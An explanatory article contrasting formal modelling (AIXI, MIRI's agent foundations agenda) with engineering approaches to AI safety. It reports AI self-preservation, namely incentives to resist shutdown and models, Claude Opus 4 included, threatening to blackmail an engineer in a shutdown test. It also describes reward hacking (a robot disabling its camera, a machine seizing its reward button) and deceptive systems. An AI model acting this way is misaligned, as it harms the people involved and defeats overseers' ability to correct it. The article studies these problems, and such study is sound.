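# Formal modelling and engineering work in AI safety research

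## What formal modelling and engineering work mean in AI safety

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend. Some researchers describe intelligent agents mathematically and try to prove things about them. Others train actual systems, test them, and fix the problems they find. Researchers disagree about how far each kind of work can be relied on and which has to come first.

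A formal model is a mathematical description of a system or problem, exact enough that a person can prove consequences from it. One example is the equation of a pendulum that swings without air resistance. Leaving out the air is an idealisation, an assumption that the modeller knows is false but makes to keep the mathematics manageable. Engineering work in AI safety means building, training, testing and repairing actual AI systems to make them safer.

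### AIXI, a formal model of an ideal agent

The best-known formal model of a general intelligent agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It is a proposal for what a machine with unlimited computing power should compute. Leike and Hutter (2015) observe in *On the Computability of AIXI* that chess becomes trivial with enough computing power, because a machine can work through the entire tree of possible moves. Driving a car or minding a child does not become trivial in the same way, because it is unclear what the machine should compute. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as extending the chess machine's method to everything, by working through the consequences of all possible actions in all the ways the universe might be.

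Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes the model as an exchange between an agent and an environment in numbered cycles. In cycle $k$, the agent takes an action $a_k$, such as moving a limb. The environment then returns an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward $r_k$. For a chess player, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The cycles continue up to the last one, $m$. The agent's only goal is to maximise its total reward, and it starts with no knowledge of how its environment works.

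To act well, AIXI has to predict, and to predict it needs hypotheses. A hypothesis here is a computer program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. AIXI starts with every such program, which would be useless without a way to weight them. It uses a weighting that Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of induction, published in 1964. A program $\ell$ bits long gets the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so every extra bit halves the weight. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Simple hypotheses therefore start with far more weight than complicated ones, but AIXI never discards a hypothesis that fits the evidence.

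As a toy example of this weighting, suppose an agent has one button and there are only two possible programs. Under the first, which is 10 bits long, every press gives a reward of 1. Under the second, which is 14 bits long, the first three presses give 1 and later presses give nothing. (The lengths are invented.) The shorter program starts with 16 times the weight of the longer one. Both programs correctly predict the first three rewards, so this ratio doesn't change, and the expected reward from a fourth press is 16/17, or about 0.94. If the fourth press gives nothing, the shorter program is permanently eliminated because its prediction was false. AIXI learns entirely by eliminating programs in this way, over infinitely many programs at once.

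Hutter's formula for the action in cycle $k$ fits on one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_m r_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program; $q$ is a program, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The last sum runs over the programs that print exactly the sequence $o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m$ when given the actions $a_1\ldots a_m$. The early part of that sequence is the agent's real past, and the rest is one possible future. The sum of $2^{-\ell(q)}$ over those programs is the weight of that future. The square brackets contain the total reward the agent would collect in that future, from the present cycle $k$ to the last cycle $m$.

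In the rest of the line, each $\sum$ over an observation and a reward takes a weighted sum over all the responses the environment might give in one cycle. Each $\max$ picks the best action for one cycle, given everything seen before it. The two alternate because the agent acts, sees what happens, and acts again. The outermost operator, $\arg\max$, returns the action that achieves the highest value, which is $a_k$. Strictly, turning the weights into probabilities requires dividing by the weight of the past, but the divisor is the same for every candidate action, so it doesn't affect the choice.

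AIXI explores even though its formula has no separate term for curiosity. An action that yields little reward now may reveal which programs are false and so raise the reward available in later cycles. The nested sums already include that benefit.

Once the machine $U$, the lifetime $m$ and the possible actions and percepts are fixed, the definition of AIXI is complete except for how to break ties, which makes proof possible. The central result, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) state it in *From AGI to ASI*, is that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights. Another agent may still do better in a particular environment. For example, a program written for chess could well beat a newly started AIXI in AIXI's first game.

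No computer, however fast, can run AIXI. The last sum requires knowing what every program prints, but some programs run forever without printing the next symbol, and no general procedure can tell which ones they are. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives this as the reason AIXI is incomputable.

An ideal might still meet a weaker standard. A quantity is limit-computable if some procedure produces a series of provisional answers that eventually settles on the right one, even if no one can tell when it has settled. In 2012 Hutter described AIXI's actions as limit-computable, but in 2015 Leike and Hutter showed that this claim was too strong for an agent with an endless future. One obstacle is that it is hard to find out whether two actions are exactly equally good, even though either would do if they are.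 Another was how the original definition valued an endless future. By changing that definition and accepting actions within a small margin of the best, they obtained a limit-computable version. They thought an ideal that failed even this test would be useless as a guide to practical research.

Programmers have built cut-down versions. The most successful that Hutter reports learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a miniature form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. That is a long way from a general agent, and Genewein and colleagues, a Google DeepMind group that includes Hutter, concede that algorithms that scale up remain elusive. They compare the situation to thermodynamics, which does not by itself provide the plans for an engine.

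A formal model may be useful even if nobody can run it. In unbounded analysis, researchers solve a problem assuming unlimited computing power, to learn what a solution would consist of. Others use such models for prediction. In *Modeling versus Implementation*, Cole Wyeth treats AIXI as an abstract stand-in for very intelligent agents and draws safety claims from it, without intending to build one.

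### How developers make current systems, and make them safer

Today's systems are built quite differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the usual stages. A developer begins with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. These weights are unrelated to Solomonoff's. In pre-training, the developer passes vast amounts of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the connections whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For its Claude Mythos 5 model, Anthropic lists public material from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic (computer-generated) data. In post-training, the developer rewards outputs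 that people prefer, or that a computer can check as correct, and penalises the others. Finally, engineers wrap the trained network in software, often called scaffolding, that lets it plan, use a web browser or other tools, and keep a memory. Nobody writes down the rule by which the finished system will choose its actions at any of these stages. Training produces that rule, which is stored in the network's connections in a form that nobody designed.

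Developers do safety engineering at each of these stages. Before training, they can remove examples of dangerous knowledge from the data. During post-training, they alternate between adjusting the model and testing it until the results look acceptable. They place filters around the finished model to detect and block harmful requests or answers, and after release they monitor the system's behaviour and correct it. Any one of these safeguards may fail, so developers use several together, a strategy that the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

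In 2026, for example, Anthropic released a single trained network in two configurations. Mythos 5 went to vetted partners who defend critical software, while Fable 5, for general release, had extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic also ran an automated assessment of the network's alignment, looking for behaviour such as deception or going along with a user's misuse. It found a low level of such behaviour, similar to that of its earlier model Opus 4.8.

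A result like that is a measurement. It gives evidence about the situations the assessors thought to create, and it lets them compare the model with an earlier one whose record in use is known. A theorem has a wider reach because it covers every case its assumptions allow, but the theorem about AIXI covers a system that no one can build.

Some theorists see a connection between formal modelling and engineering work. A network that learns to predict internet-scale data is also learning to compress it, and Genewein and colleagues argue that one can view this as a resource-limited version of Solomonoff's method. They add that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

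### The restriction claim and the ordering claim

Arguments for formal work can involve two claims that are easily confused. The restriction claim is that AI safety research should address only what researchers can formally model. The ordering claim is that formal groundwork must come before safety work on specific algorithms. A person can hold either claim without the other.

In their research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein argue that certain theoretical insights have to come first where mistakes can cost lives, but they do not restrict safety work to theory. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that concentrates on the risks of smarter-than-human AI. They expect that aligning real systems will take much more work, most of which cannot begin until working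 designs exist. For example, someone will have to explain why a given practical system solves the problem that the theory describes. They call program verification (proving that code does what it should) absolutely crucial, but leave it out of the agenda because plenty of others already work on it.

An engineer who certifies the controller of a warehouse robot would be an example of the opposite combination. She writes a specification, an exact statement of what the robot must never do, such as moving into a space where its sensors register a person. She then builds a mathematical model of this one controller and proves that it meets the specification. If she cannot model some part of the robot's behaviour, she declines to certify it, however well it did in trials. Her work is restricted in this way, but she can start today, on a specific algorithm, without a general theory of intelligence.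 Muehlhauser and Hibbard observe that formal methods of this sort apply only to particular systems that already exist. They consider this lack of foresight a weakness, although the engineer's job is only to certify such a system.

This difference determines which objections apply to each position. If large neural networks turn out to be too hard to describe exactly, the engineer loses most of what she works on, but Soares and Fallenstein can still argue that theory should guide later engineering. If powerful systems arrive before the theory is ready, that weakens the claim that theory should come first, but the engineer can continue her work as before.

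### The dispute since 2013

MIRI turned to mathematics at the beginning of 2013, when it also gave up its old name, the Singularity Institute. That April, in a post titled *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, it announced that it would spend less on public outreach and focus its research mainly on the mathematics of "Friendly AI", its phrase for a stably self-improving AI with humane values. It divided the open problems into philosophical ones, which were still too confused to state precisely, and mathematical ones, and hoped eventually to turn the philosophical problems into mathematical ones. Some of its reasons were practical. Mathematicians can work on a precisely stated problem without sharing MIRI's views about the future, and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had commented on one draft result within hours of its appearing online. This work later became known as agent foundations, the mathematical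 and philosophical study of what it means to reason, decide and pursue goals, for the sake of AI safety.

Before deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, became the dominant method, nobody had a working design for a highly capable general system, so safety engineers had little to study. Deep learning gave them systems to work on, but the argument over formal modelling and engineering continued. In June 2026, Genewein and colleagues still described the gap between the ideal framework and deep learning as an open problem, and acknowledged that people may build superintelligent systems before anyone closes it.

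## The case for putting formal groundwork first

Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge in their 2014 agenda that although theory has often preceded application, in many cases people built things that worked before anyone could explain why. They wanted researchers to deliberately develop the theory first for smarter-than-human AI, because mistakes there could kill people.

MIRI had described its intended order a year earlier in *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013), where Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, uses the study of causes as an example. For centuries philosophers asked how anyone could learn what causes what, and some thought it impossible, or possible only by experiment. In the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that people can sometimes infer causes from data without an experiment. Engineers then wrote software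 that does it in seconds. Muehlhauser places each part of the Friendly AI problem somewhere on the same path. The goal of keeping an AI benevolent while it rewrites its own code was still largely philosophy, though researchers had turned toy versions of two pieces of it into mathematics. Solomonoff's method of prediction was already mathematics, but engineers had working approximations only for very limited uses.

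Muehlhauser thought the step from philosophy to mathematics was the weak one, because people are fairly good at turning mathematics into machines but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving something out. Some sophisticated thinkers had declared that Solomonoff's method completely solves the problem of learning from experience, and he thought they were wrong for subtle reasons. A mistake of that kind could be fatal in the first self-improving AI. That risk is a reason both to start early and to distrust any formal model that seems to have captured the whole problem.

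Soares extended the case in *MIRI's Approach* (2015). None of these texts sets the argument out line by line, but together they yield something like this:

1. A mistake in the design of a smarter-than-human system could be catastrophic, and people might be unable to correct it afterwards.
2. Tests alone, however extensive, cannot justify confidence that such a system will behave well outside the tests.
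3. Justified confidence also requires a formal understanding of what problem the system has to solve and why this particular system will solve it.
4. Researchers can work out what the problem is before the system exists.
5. They have not done so yet, because they could not write the program even for a much easier version of the problem.
6. Ordinary AI research may produce powerful systems without producing this understanding.

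*Conclusion:* researchers should work on the formal problem now, well before anyone makes design decisions about smarter-than-human systems.

The first premise rests on the argument that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. Soares and Fallenstein therefore expect a very capable system to have incentives by default to acquire resources and to resist people who try to switch it off or modify it. Someone who rejects this premise has little reason to accept the conclusion, because ordinary trial and error would then be enough.

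### A circuit that became a radio

The standard illustration of the limits of testing is an experiment described in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002), in which a genetic algorithm designed circuits. Such an algorithm tries a batch of designs, recombines and alters the ones that score best, and repeats. The experimenters wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady frequency. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), a few of the circuits worked as intended, but another generated no oscillation of its own. It picked up the radio hum of a nearby computer and passed it on to the measuring instrument, which registered a steady signal.

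Soares points out that the radio would have been useless if the two experimenters had needed a robust oscillator, one that works on many circuit boards whether or not there is a computer in the room. Testing their algorithm first on a simulated board, with every feature they considered relevant, would not have revealed the problem, because nobody would have thought to include the fact that the tracks on a circuit board can act as an aerial. If a simple search can surprise its designers like this, Soares reasons, a smarter-than-human one will do so far more often. He still considers testing essential, but thinks the designers also need to know how the search works and why it should produce only acceptable solutions.

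The experiment is good evidence that a system can pass a test for the wrong reason, but weaker evidence that formal understanding is the remedy. An engineer modelling the board mathematically would probably have left out the radio waves for the same reason the imagined simulation did. However, a more exact statement of the task might have helped. Writing down "oscillates on any such board, in any room" would have given the engineer a reason to test the board again in another room.

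### The diamond program

Soares and Fallenstein split formal understanding into two parts. The designers need to know precisely what problem the system should solve, and precisely why a particular practical system will solve it. An explanation of why a system works has to wait until somebody has designed it. The agenda is mostly about stating the problem, which can be done before then.

Soares proposes finding the parts of the problem that nobody understands by asking what people would still not know how to do if the whole task were much easier, for example if they had unlimited computing power and a very simple goal. Some problems then disappear. Soares's example is an indestructible box that displays pictures and questions about them, then scores the answers. With enough computing power, a programmer could get excellent scores using a cut-down version of AIXI, which would give the answers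 that its surviving hypotheses about the box predicted would score highest. In this sense people know how to solve computer vision in principle, and the remaining work is to do it on a real machine. Soares puts most AI research, including deep learning, in this category. MIRI looked for problems that nobody could solve even in principle.

His main example is a computer the size of Jupiter, with internet access and several robotic factories and laboratories. The goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The example sets no limits on how the machine makes the diamond or what it takes apart to get the carbon. Roughly, the program has to model the world, predict the outcome of each possible plan, and rank the outcomes by how much diamond they contain.

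A programmer might begin by adapting AIXI, which already weights hypotheses by simplicity. Simplified to a choice between complete plans, the program would compute

$$\arg\max_{p}\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}\,D(q,p)$$

where $p$ is a plan, the sum runs over every program $q$ that fits the observations so far, and $D(q,p)$ is the amount of diamond in the future that $q$ describes if the machine carries out $p$. In AIXI the place of $D$ belongs to the total reward. Reward is easy to add up, because every hypothesis prints it as a number. No hypothesis prints the amount of diamond, so the programmer has to write a function that looks inside $q$ and finds the carbon atoms.

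The difficulty is that $q$ can be any program. One hypothesis might keep a list of atoms and their positions, and another might store a quantum field without listing any atoms. Both might predict the same camera images, but a function that counts atoms in the first would return nonsense for the second. The machine might also begin with a model made of atoms and later replace it with one made of protons, neutrons and electrons, and its goal would still have to apply after the change. Soares and Fallenstein call this the ontology identification problem. In 2015, Soares reported that nobody knew how to write such a function, even by brute force.

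Prediction is also difficult because the Jupiter-sized computer is part of the universe it is modelling. If both are deterministic, there is only one plan the computer will carry out, yet the program has to work out what would happen under all the others. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the problem with an agent that plays against an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does. Neither copy can physically affect the other, so a standard causal calculation holds the opponent's move fixed and recommends betrayal. But the copies are bound to make the same move, so they could both have cooperated and done better. A correct calculation has to account for that logical link, and nobody had a general rule for finding such links, for example when the opponent runs the same algorithm in a different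 programming language or makes the same choice only 98% of the time.

The programmer could avoid the search for carbon atoms by going back to maximising reward and having a supervisor press a reward button whenever the machine makes diamond, but the machine would then be maximising button presses. It will select a plan to seize the button if that plan is predicted to produce more presses than making diamond. The picture-and-question box had to be indestructible for the same reason.

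### From Poe to Deep Blue

The diamond example shows that people are ignorant of something, and Soares and his colleagues use the history of chess to show that this ignorance matters. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe published an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a touring automaton that supposedly played chess. He argued, correctly, that it concealed a human player, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess. Poe reasoned that gears can do arithmetic, as in Charles Babbage's calculating machine, because each step follows necessarily from the one before. In chess, he argued, no move follows necessarily from the position, and the opponent can interrupt any plan. He thought one could prove the point without examining the machine.

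In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how to program a computer to play perfect chess. The program lays out every possible continuation as a tree, which is finite because the game is drawn after enough moves without a capture or pawn move. It marks each finished game as a win, a loss or a draw, then works backwards, giving each earlier position the best mark that the player to move can reach. Perfect play means always moving to the position with the best mark. The tree contains every reply the opponent could make, so the opponent's freedom is not the obstacle Poe thought it was.

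The tree is far too large for any real computer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, recounts what followed in *Unbounded analysis*. Shannon went on to describe weaker but feasible programs, which search only part of the tree and judge the positions they reach by, for example, counting the pieces. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper. This took several new ideas, including alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the choice of move. Yudkowsky accepts that an unbounded solution may be decades away from a practical one, but he claims that someone who cannot solve a problem with infinite computing power certainly cannot solve it with less. He adds that showing Poe the code of Deep Blue and hiding Shannon's ideal outline would not have helped him, because the code is much more complicated.

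Taken literally, Yudkowsky's principle is hard to deny, because any program that works on a real computer would also work on an unlimited one. Whoever has a practical solution therefore already has an unbounded one. But someone can have a program without understanding it. The principle supports the ordering claim only if the understanding has to come first, and trained neural networks show that it doesn't. Soares and Fallenstein themselves remark that nobody could plausibly write down a rule for recognising cats in pictures, whereas people can specify a system that learns one. The developers of today's language models likewise had an algorithm search for their programs, without first working out what the finished program would have to do.

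Soares could reply that trained networks are practical answers to problems already solved in principle. Any task whose results can be scored can be attacked by brute force, and that includes captioning and conversation. He also points out that the founders of Google DeepMind named the completion of Shane Legg's thesis, a theoretical treatment of reinforcement learning, as one of four signs that the time was right for practical work. This suggests that the theory gave some practitioners confidence, but it does not show that they needed it to build anything. Hutter and his colleagues at the same company have since conceded that this theory was not the main driver of modern AI.

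Ignorance of the unbounded solution does not show that it is too early to build capable systems, and MIRI's writers never thought it did. Soares wrote in 2015 that trial and error had led to many useful applications of deep networks without a theory of why they work so well. The danger, according to the 2014 agenda, was that systems made from poorly understood heuristics might reach superintelligence for reasons that nobody quite understands. Chess programs would have revealed the lack of a theory by losing, but a system with the wrong goals might show no sign of a problem until it was too late.

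The argument therefore needs a narrower claim than the chess story suggests, namely that without an exact statement of the problem, nobody can be confident that a trained system has solved it. In post-training, people often score the outputs, and a system might score well without having the goals they hoped for. Soares doubted that reward from a supervisor much less intelligent than the system could always ensure the right behaviour. The history of chess cannot show whether human judgement combined with other tests is good enough, because that is a question about trained systems.

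Building something can also reveal what the problem is. Yudkowsky allows that Poe might have accepted that a machine could check whether a chess move is legal, tried to build one, added gears to choose among the legal moves, and so arrived at the idea of search. But he objects that gears are slow and expensive, and that someone at a whiteboard might reach the same idea sooner. This objection is reasonable for gears but less persuasive where researchers can train a small network in an afternoon, although he would answer that some problems, such as reasoning about changes to one's own code, had no natural representation in the AI programs of the time.

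### How MIRI chose its problems

The diamond example leads to two of the six topics in the 2014 agenda, realistic world-models and decision theory. A third topic is logical uncertainty. For example, a box might contain a complicated machine that takes in a ball and drops it from one of two chutes. A reasoner might know exactly how the machine works and still be unable to say which chute the ball will come out of, because the calculation is too long. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes. The fourth topic, which the agenda calls Vingean reflection after the novelist Vernor Vinge, concerns an agent that designs a smarter successor. The agent cannot approve the design by checking what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter.

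The last two topics are tolerating the programmers' errors, which includes building an agent that will let people shut it down, and learning what people value. To show how value learning could go wrong, Soares and Fallenstein imagine training examples that label happy people as good and suffering people as bad. The simplest rule that fits the examples might favour human-shaped objects that imitate happiness, and an agent that learned this rule might fill the world with smiling puppets.

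Soares and Fallenstein used four criteria to choose these topics. A problem had to be tractable, meaning that researchers could make progress on it immediately, and uncrowded, which ruled out program verification. It also had to be focused, meaning useful specifically for building aligned systems and not just intelligent ones. Finally, it had to be a problem that people could not safely hand over to early AI systems. No one could trust a deceptive system to design one that does not deceive, whereas an automated engineer with poor eyesight could still do good work on computer vision.

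The filter for focus was the most troublesome. Soares and Fallenstein admit that decision theory and logical uncertainty strike some people as general AI research, and that progress on them might make it easier to build intelligent systems of any kind. They argue that progress would help aligned systems much more, because someone could build a powerful system with a flawed theory of decisions but could not make it trustworthy. By 2015 Soares listed only three filters, and focus was no longer among them. The omission matters because the researcher Wei Dai gave up decision theory partly for fear that such work could speed up AI and leave less time to make it safe, as Rice and Manheim (2022) report in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*.

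All this work was meant to be one stage in a longer process. Yudkowsky described the stages in an email reproduced in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016), a reply to reviewers whom a large charitable funder had asked to assess MIRI's papers. At first people have only a vague worry, for instance that it might be dangerous to be the one holding an AI's off switch. Then someone recognises an open problem, which is how to give an agent goals that leave it no incentive to cause or prevent the pressing of the switch. Next comes a solution that assumes unlimited computing power, and much later one that works with the machine learning techniques in use by then.

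Yudkowsky expected most of the benefit to come early in this sequence. The first proposal for the off switch, by Stuart Armstrong, failed completely, yet Yudkowsky counted it as a large advance because anyone who had seen it would know the problem existed. When the proof of a MIRI result looked difficult, he took it as a sign that the researchers were still confused, and he expected the techniques people would eventually use to have very simple cores.

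He also acknowledged that unbounded analysis can go wrong. Nobody can run the code, so some mistakes survive that a computer would expose at once. A theorist can also assume away the source of the confusion. For example, an agent can easily approve its successor if it can simulate it exactly, but this requires the successor to be smaller than the agent. Or a theorist can use a symbol for the confusing part without explaining how to calculate it. AIXI's definition assumes that nothing in the environment can damage the agent, and nobody had an unbounded solution for an agent that can drop an anvil on its own head. Adding a term to the formula for "the value of all effects on the agent's hardware" would not solve the problem unless someone explained how to calculate that term. Yudkowsky's warning sign for both of these errors is that the paper was too easy to write.

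### How strong a claim anyone made

None of these writers held the restriction claim. In 2015 Soares strongly endorsed research on other routes to superintelligence, such as emulating human brains, and called international coordination an important task that MIRI had chosen not to take on. In 2016 one reviewer recommended work on a well-known flaw that made a popular learning algorithm systematically too optimistic. Soares agreed that this was a good place to focus effort, and said that machine learning researchers were already well placed to do it. MIRI chose its work based on what it thought a small group could add, so its choices are weak evidence of what it thought other people should stop doing.

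Soares wrote that practical advanced AI systems would "almost certainly not be logic-based", and he agreed with a reviewer that people would probably be unable to prove strong claims about the systems they build. MIRI used logic because it was the best available tool for writing down statements like "this program outputs 7". Soares wanted MIRI's work on theorem provers, programs that check or construct proofs, to nudge specialists in program verification towards tools that could handle systems that change themselves.

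Some researchers make a stronger case than others for putting theory first. Soares and Fallenstein usually write that early theory will make it *easier* to design aligned systems, although they also call it unlikely that anyone could align a superintelligent system built from heuristics that nobody understood. In a 2018 remark quoted by Rice and Manheim, Abram Demski, another MIRI researcher, went further and called safety work fairly hopeless while people remain so confused about what intelligence and agency are. The essay *Why Agent Foundations?* describes a cluster of researchers who think substantive progress on alignment is unlikely until someone has answered the foundational questions. The stronger versions are much harder to defend, because any useful safety technique developed without the theory counts against them but is consistent with the weaker version.

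Soares's own account of the disagreement is more useful than the chess analogy. He and the reviewers agreed on how likely people were to have a principled understanding of the first smarter-than-human systems. He thought they disagreed about how hard it would be to align such systems without that understanding, and he was more pessimistic. He also thought it was easier than they did for basic research to change which kind of powerful AI comes first, and compared such a change to the shift from hand-written expert systems to deep learning. The conclusion depends on this second belief, though the six premises above do not include it. If theorists cannot influence what developers build, an understanding that applies only to some other kind of system will not protect anyone.

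### Whether anyone meant to build the theory

Years later, people familiar with this work still disagreed about its purpose. In *Modeling versus Implementation*, Wyeth writes that MIRI, as he understands it, had intended to build "principled glass-box agents" based on Bayesian decision theory, meaning agents whose reasoning their designers can inspect. He thinks this is why many researchers close to MIRI still hope to turn their theories into working code. He himself uses formal models mainly to predict what very intelligent agents would do.

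A commenter replied that this was wrong because reliable agents had been only an eventual goal, much as a teenager studying physics might hope to build rockets one day while knowing how much there is still to learn. The commenter said the immediate purpose was deconfusion, which means replacing a muddled question with one clear enough to work on. The commenter is almost certainly David Manheim, since the comment mentions helping Issa Rice write a paper on how such research could be useful, and Manheim was Rice's only co-author.

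In that paper, Rice and Manheim separate four arguments for the research. It might have some incidental use for safety, or it might reduce confusion about agency. It might also yield a theory precise enough to build an agent from the ground up, or one precise enough to predict how any AI system will behave, including one whose internals nobody understands. The commenter recalled that only two of the four arguments involved building agents, but by the paper's definitions only one does, which strengthens his argument.

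The documents from the time mostly support him too. In 2015 Soares wrote that the point of a formal understanding was not to run the resulting algorithms, just as Deep Blue did not compute the full game tree of chess. But the ambition Wyeth describes, to build an agent from the ground up, was real, though the published plan did not depend on it. In the same essay, Soares expected any highly reliable AI to need at least some components built that way. Rice and Manheim quote Demski, who expected in 2020 that people would eventually be able to build whole agents that way, and Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2006 about knowing enough to make a working rationalist "out of toothpicks and rubber bands".

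The two accounts imply very different standards for success. If the aim is to make designers less confused, even an incomplete theory could help people who work with neural networks. Theorists who want to create a new kind of agent have to produce something that can compete with deep learning. Wyeth hopes they succeed but suspects it will be rather hard.

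## The case for working on the systems actually being built

Deep learning has so far won out over other approaches to AI, and many safety researchers conclude that they should study the systems it produces. They think people learn how to make AI safe mainly by trying to make a particular system safe and seeing where the attempt fails. Researchers who hold this view can still find theory useful.

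Experiments matter because sensible people have been wrong about AI in ways that more argument would probably not have corrected. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were still debating in 2019 whether anyone could get an AI to understand human values. The worry made sense for systems of the time such as AlphaGo Zero, which had mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself, because nobody knew how to teach human values to a program like that. Developers then began training networks on enormous quantities of human writing, and the networks picked up a good working knowledge of what people care about. Researchers learned from these systems that the problem had shifted from getting a model to understand human values to getting it to act on them.

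A safety method also has to fit what companies deploy. Soares hoped that basic research might change which kind of powerful AI comes first, whereas engineers take the kind of AI as given. Even interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, have moved towards the engineers' approach. For years, the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic aimed at something like a complete account of those networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) announced that the DeepMind team would instead try to solve safety problems directly and measure its progress by experiment. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favours work likely to help within about 18 months.

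Problems are also safer to find in weak systems than in strong ones. A model that tries to blackmail an imaginary engineer harms no one, and its developer can retrain it. Some researchers deliberately create misbehaving models to study, which they call model organisms, after the fruit flies that biologists breed. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit a safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough, writes in a passage that Transformer quotes that alignment is easier than people expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He argues that new models are expensive and improve gradually, so no single one will suddenly gain a decisive advantage. This view contradicts the first premise of the argument for groundwork, that people might be unable to correct a mistake afterwards. LeCun adds a historical argument, that working machines have usually come before the theory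 that explains them.

### A cleaning robot and a forecast

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, is a founding document of sorts for the engineering view. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges when people give a machine learning system the wrong objective, train it carelessly or make some other mistake building it. They wanted problems "ready for experimentation today" and chose five, which they illustrated with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer (a negative side effect). It might switch off its camera so that it sees no mess (reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the job). Its owner cannot check every decision about what to throw away, so it has to learn from occasional supervision (scalable oversight). It should try new ways of mopping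 without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). What it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) credits this agenda with turning philosophers' worries into technical research. The paper traces several later fields to the agenda, including interpretability and AI control, which tries to limit the harm a misbehaving system can do.

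MIRI wanted an exact statement of the problem, but Amodei and his colleagues let researchers begin without one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) quotes their definition of an accident, in which a designer had a "perhaps informally specified" objective in mind but the system did something harmful and unexpected. Researchers can see that a robot should not break a vase and start testing remedies, but they cannot prove that it will cause no accidents, because nobody has written down exactly what counts as one. The 2016 problems were also still some distance from practice. *Revisited* matches three of them to real cases and examines the difficulties that such frameworks do not adequately address.

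Paul Christiano, another of the six authors, made a bolder argument later that year in an essay called *Prosaic AI Alignment*. He used "prosaic AI" to mean a highly capable system built from known techniques, without new insight into how intelligence works. He thought a large neural network could plausibly replicate "fast" human cognition, roughly what a person does in a moment without deliberating. Simple additions such as memory and attention might then bring it to human level, and the whole system might be trained with some form of reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system according to the rewards its actions earn.

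Christiano argued that if AI developed this way, which he did not claim was certain, nobody would know how to align it, and building it might not teach anyone how. He added that researchers could start work on the problem at once because the ingredients already existed. In MIRI's chess story, Poe lacked an insight that the builders of Deep Blue had. Christiano asked what would happen if no insight was missing for AI. Daniel Dewey, who assessed MIRI's research for a funder, likewise preferred systems that learn to reason from human data.

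Christiano wrote the essay before anyone had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In *Returning to ARC*, he judges it a good description of AI in 2026, and he expects the changes between now and broadly superhuman AI to be, if anything, smaller than those of the past ten years. The essay's accuracy after a decade of such change is good evidence that researchers could have prepared for the systems people went on to build, but weaker evidence about the next ten years. Christiano regrets that the essay dwelt on inventing new methods and underrated the scientific study of how trained systems behave, which he now thinks should make up the large majority of alignment work.

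### Teaching Claude not to blackmail

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of such work. In 2025 Anthropic put models from many developers into invented dilemmas. In the best known, a model that handles a company's email learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the same research, also titled *Teaching Claude why*.

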